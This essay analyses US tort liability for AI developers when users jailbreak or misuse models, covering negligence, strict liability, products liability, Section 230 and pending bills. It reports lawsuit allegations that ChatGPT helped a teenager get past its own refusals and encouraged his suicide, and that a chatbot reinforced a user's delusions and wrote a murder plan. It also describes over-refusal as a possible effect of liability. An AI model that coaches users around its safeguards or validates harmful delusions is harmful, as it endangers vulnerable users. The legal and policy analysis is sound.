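A jailbreak's sophistication is an unreliable test of the developer's care. An expert may spend months finding a jailbreak and then publish it, after which a beginner can copy it in a minute. Once the developer has had time to respond, its excuse should get weaker, however clever the original discovery was. Conversely, a very simple jailbreak may be one that no careful tester had thought of. A better test would be whether the developer knew or should have known about the weakness, and how much a repair would have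 cost.

Punishing the person who bypassed the safeguard wouldn't settle the developer's liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. It would also hold developers criminally liable for some public harms and systemic risks, so it doesn't limit blame to one party.

### Would a stronger safeguard have stopped this attacker?

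Even if the hospital proves that the developer carelessly failed to monitor its model, it must still prove factual cause. To do so, it must show that monitoring would probably have stopped the attacker, even though the attacker could have opened another account or switched to a different model.

In the earlier example, the $2 million system would have cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, so leaving it out was plainly careless. But halving the risk would have prevented, on average, only half of the disasters that happen without the system. A victim with no other evidence could therefore show only a 50% chance that it would have made a difference, and the standard of proof is more than 50%. On those figures, a developer could carelessly double the risk without being held liable. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from the $50 million programme to the $200 million one cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%,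 which would have prevented about 80% of the catastrophes, so a victim could win with that figure.

Real cases usually offer more specific evidence, such as developer logs, which may show that the attacker asked for help with each step, failed without it and succeeded with it. Courts also require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear and causation is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), about a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. The federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Under that approach, the hacked hospital's evidence that monitoring was needed to stop hackers would also help to prove that the lack of monitoring caused the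 harm.

A plaintiff would find it harder to answer evidence that the same help was freely available elsewhere. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within 18 months. If he is right, a developer sued in 2028 may argue that its safeguards could only have inconvenienced an attacker. Every careless developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others, and the victim might recover from none of them. The plaintiff's best response is to focus on what this attacker knew and tried, since many criminals use the tool they already have.

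Ramakrishnan points out that victims will find it harder to show which model an attacker used if its weights are public, because the developer has no record of the conversation. Companies can therefore be harder to sue when they choose this riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, because a jury can find a company careless for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

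### A user who broke the rules

*Raine v. OpenAI* is an early test of the argument that a developer is excused when a user bypasses its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and suggested how he could get past its refusals, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. They also allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release the model a day before a Google launch, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

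In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blames misuse. It says Adam broke terms of use that forbid users to bypass safeguards or ask for help harming themselves, and that require parental consent for anyone under 18. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that the model passed thorough testing before release, including tests on users' mental health, and that he already had a mental illness. The testing claim concerns breach and the illness claim concerns causation, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the bypass alone.

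The terms of use are a weak defence by themselves. A company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, a manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A teenager getting around a chatbot's refusals doesn't seem extraordinary. If a jury thinks Adam was partly at fault, California's comparative negligence rule would reduce the damages, not eliminate them. Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to July 2026, discusses the complaint and the answer but reports no ruling on the defence.

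Even a victory for OpenAI in *Raine* might not help a developer sued by the hospital. Adam was the user and had supposedly accepted the terms, while the hospital had not accepted any terms or done anything wrong. The developer would therefore have to argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause. But Adam's parents can argue that OpenAI should have protected a vulnerable customer, and the hospital can't make that argument because it was never a customer.

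The North Carolina lawsuit over the alleged murder plan challenges the safeguards themselves. According to Law360, it alleges that ChatGPT wrote the plan after reinforcing the woman's false beliefs that her husband mistreated her and that a divorce would leave her penniless. The suit also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. If she only talked to the chatbot and it went along with her, OpenAI can't compare her to the employer who cut a hole in the safety gate, and would have to defend how the product worked in ordinary use.

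Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine" would make such a case easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from clearly flawed behaviour alone, such as a chatbot confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting against him. Without that rule, the North Carolina plaintiff must identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, since a desire for engagement isn't itself a breach. Two candidates are a system that recognises worsening delusions and a reliable refusal to help plan a killing. The refusal is easier to defend as reasonable care, because it would inconvenience very few honest users. But it might not have changed the outcome if the woman had already decided to kill her husband and didn't need a chatbot's plan.

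## Should misuse be judged by negligence, a stricter rule or no liability at all?

RAND's primer describes negligence law and doesn't argue for replacing it, though it suggests that legislators clarify the rules or add safety requirements. Some other writers want developers to be liable for some misuse even if they were careful, and others would exempt them from liability for misuse even if they were careless. In 2026, Ramakrishnan published a qualified defence of the negligence standard, which is his own view and not RAND's.

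### Strict liability

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay if the debris injures a neighbour, however careful the company was. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* puts advanced AI in this category, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for this in detail.

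Weil's Noema essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, predicts that a developer probably won't have to pay for harm caused by a jailbreak if it took the standard precautions. Weil compares this to a car accident. If a driver hits somebody with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, checking whether a developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model at all.

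In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that strict liability would produce better safety research, because negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million inventing a safeguard that would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A court is unlikely to find the developer negligent for not using a safeguard that nobody has invented, so under negligence it saves $5 million by skipping the research. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so doing the research would leave it $15 million better off.

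Ramakrishnan disputes the claim that negligence can't cover the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, for example, the court held that a company could be negligent for selling a drug at all. He adds that a developer would invite punitive damages by telling a jury that it released a dangerous model because it didn't know how to make the model safe. His argument works when the developer shouldn't have released the model, but it doesn't help a victim when the release was reasonable and the developer took every established precaution, which is the case Weil cares about most.

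Ramakrishnan thinks the developer often shouldn't pay when a user misuses its model. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the funds. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft simply because its model taught programming well.

Ramakrishnan's broader objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit their models create. Say a coding feature earns its developer $3 million, gives other people $20 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, and leads to $5 million in thefts. Society is $18 million better off with the feature, but a developer that must pay for the thefts loses $2 million and will remove it. He expects the same pressure to affect individual answers. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses dosage information for self-harm, it will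 train the model to refuse many harmless questions about medicine.

The coding teacher is a weaker objection to Weil's actual proposal, which covers only harm that comes from what makes an activity abnormally dangerous. Programming lessons probably wouldn't qualify. A model that can design a new pathogen might. But Ramakrishnan has objections to this narrower rule too:

- Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity and not the result of improper use.
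- Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common.
- It is hard to say which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code is useful to attackers and defenders alike.

The point about sellers is the most serious obstacle in court, because the developer only supplied the model that the hospital's attacker used. The point about common usage is less convincing while only a few companies can train the most powerful models. A legislature could override both, but it would still have to decide which capabilities to cover.

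Weil argues that governments should pay for AI's benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model handles a particular request. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for honest work but could be used in an attack. The developer gets the same grant whether or not its model answers, but risks paying damages only if it does. To offset that risk, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular users, which no government is likely to manage. Weil's case is stronger when a precaution places little burden on honest users, as with some monitoring, because strict liability would then mostly encourage developers to adopt the precaution.

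### Little or no liability for developers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, thinks liability should attach to AI applications, not the underlying models. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Existing law gives this view some support. Ramakrishnan cites *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which California's Supreme Court doubted that the maker of a non-defective component could insure against the dangers of every product that might include it.

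Ng's distinction works best when another company builds a specific product with the model, such as a medical chatbot, and can test it for that purpose. It works badly for the hospital because the attacker used the developer's own hosted service. The developer supplied both the model and the application, so there is no other application company to sue.

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, would rather rely on contracts, in which developers and their customers agree who bears which risks. This could suit a bank that buys an AI system and has lawyers to negotiate the terms, but the hospital never had the chance to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model.

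The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, wants the law to punish people who use AI to do harm and to leave model development alone. But prosecutors may never find the attacker, and a prison sentence wouldn't replace the hospital's equipment. Tort law also routinely holds more than one person responsible for the same injury, so the attacker's guilt doesn't by itself excuse a developer whose carelessness helped him.

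Supporters of an exemption could make a stronger case by pointing to vaccines. Lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the American market until Congress limited their liability in 1986. But Congress also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. Without a similar fund, an exemption for AI developers would leave the hospital to bear the whole loss.

Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he doesn't say how much liability developers should face instead. He accepts that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early so that developers don't withdraw useful features, and he thinks negligence has the advantage of already giving judges ways to do this. The drawback of this flexibility is that neither the hospital nor the developer can know in advance which claims a judge will dismiss.

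### Is a model a product?

The hospital could also sue under products liability, which most states allow injured bystanders to do. A plaintiff must usually show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Some of these claims require proof much like that for negligence, but the details can favour victims. For example, Ramakrishnan quotes a California jury instruction on design defects that requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

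Courts haven't settled whether software is a product, and they have long been reluctant to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. The same court suggested that faulty software might be one. A California trial court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was.

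*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a Florida teenager's suicide, produced the first major ruling on chatbots. In May 2025 federal trial judge Anne Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The hospital would therefore do better to base its claim on missing safeguards than on the content of the hacking advice. Conway ruled before hearing any evidence, and the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

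Even if other courts agree with Conway, products liability would miss some kinds of misuse. Ramakrishnan points out that it covers products that a business sells or distributes, so it wouldn't cover misuse by a thief who steals a model's weights. It probably also excludes a developer that publishes weights with no commercial motive, although negligence still applies. He also worries that products liability would confuse jurors. If the real complaint is that a company did too little testing, asking the jury to compare "alternative designs" is a roundabout way to decide it, because most of a model's behaviour comes from training and isn't directly designed by engineers.

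### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot told users. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. Another court could find that the output is speech, but that wouldn't end every misuse case. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and a careless AI developer has no such intention.

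Section 230 protects a website that hosts a user's hacking guide, but it may not protect a company whose chatbot writes the guide, because the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the section wouldn't protect AI-generated text. OpenAI has still raised it as a defence in *Raine*. The defence would be more plausible if a model repeated a passage from someone else's website. It would be even weaker than it is for generated text if the hospital sued over a failure to suspend the attacker's account.

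### What statutes and bills would change

Legislators can set different rules for different kinds of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, products liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI. In a narrower project, which its Council approved in October 2024, the American Law Institute is looking for principles grounded in existing tort doctrines, so it is more likely to refine negligence than to invent a new system. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence carries extra weight because he is helping to lead that project.

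Several proposals would go further. Of the measures in this table, only California's is in force.

| Measure | Status | Developer's position if someone alters or misuses its model |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Can't plead that the AI acted on its own, but can still blame the user |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill from September 2025 | Faces federal claims modelled on products liability; a business that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system can be liable as its developer |
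| Hawley and Murphy's bill | US Senate bill from autumn 2026 | Faces civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | US House draft from October 2026 | Faces easier lawsuits from third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Model text for states | Liable for a defective model unless it proves "substantial alteration" |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Model text for states, July 2026 | Liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault or defect |

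AB 316 would help the hospital only slightly. It also applies to people who modify or use AI, so an attacker who fine-tuned a model couldn't blame the model either.

Federal proposals are moving quickly. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for AI misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Early the next morning, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Republican Josh Hawley's bill as upcoming, and by that evening Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Because the bill concerns agents, it seems more likely to help the hospital if the model itself carried out the intrusion than if it only explained how to do it.

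A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* called it draft legislation.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a much broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The override matters most to the hospital because, if it covered ordinary negligence claims as well as statutes written for AI, the hospital could lose its state lawsuit and would need Congress to give it another way to sue.

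The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* deals with altered models in the most detail. A developer would escape responsibility as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else made a "substantial alteration" that was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration must have changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering don't count, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible.

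Under this definition, a jailbreak would almost never excuse the developer. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model wouldn't either, since every developer now knows that people do this. The hospital would still have to show that the model was defective, but a court would consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Following the state of the art wouldn't be a complete defence.

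The Future of Life Institute's companion bill requires no defect. According to *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would apply when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on one hospital might not qualify, but a nationwide attack probably would. A developer that publishes weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified copies. The bill avoids Ramakrishnan's problem of deciding which capabilities are abnormally dangerous, because liability depends on the size of the harm. It doesn't answer his point about benefits, since the developer of a valuable security tool would still pay if criminals used it to cause a disaster.

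### When the harm is larger than the company

None of these rules lets victims collect more than a developer and its insurers can pay. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a developer worse incentives than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt it. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $250 billion. Under strict liability, a disaster costs the company its $10 billion either way, so it has a financial reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, if it chose the safer release, a jury might find that it took reasonable care, and the company would survive. He also warns that a company already facing ruin may gamble on even riskier projects because it has little left to lose.

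Weil would deal with uninsurable disasters by making developers pay punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

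That award is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and suggests they also require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that no insurer would cover couldn't release its model. But the near-miss scheme works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes, and an epidemic started with a model's help might come without warning.

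Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their own models. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may help a plaintiff prove causation, and it shows that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Strict liability wouldn't remove this problem, and under it a careful investigation would no longer help the company defend itself. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it, and perhaps make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they never hired independent evaluators. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep safety records for six years and let courts draw conclusions against those that can't produce them, so a company couldn't benefit from skipping tests.

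Ramakrishnan has become less confident that liability is enough. In his September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he believed highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and wanted the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt. Weil still prefers liability as the main tool because regulators know less about the technology than developers do. But he accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight models, and for protecting weights from foreign governments that damages would not deter.
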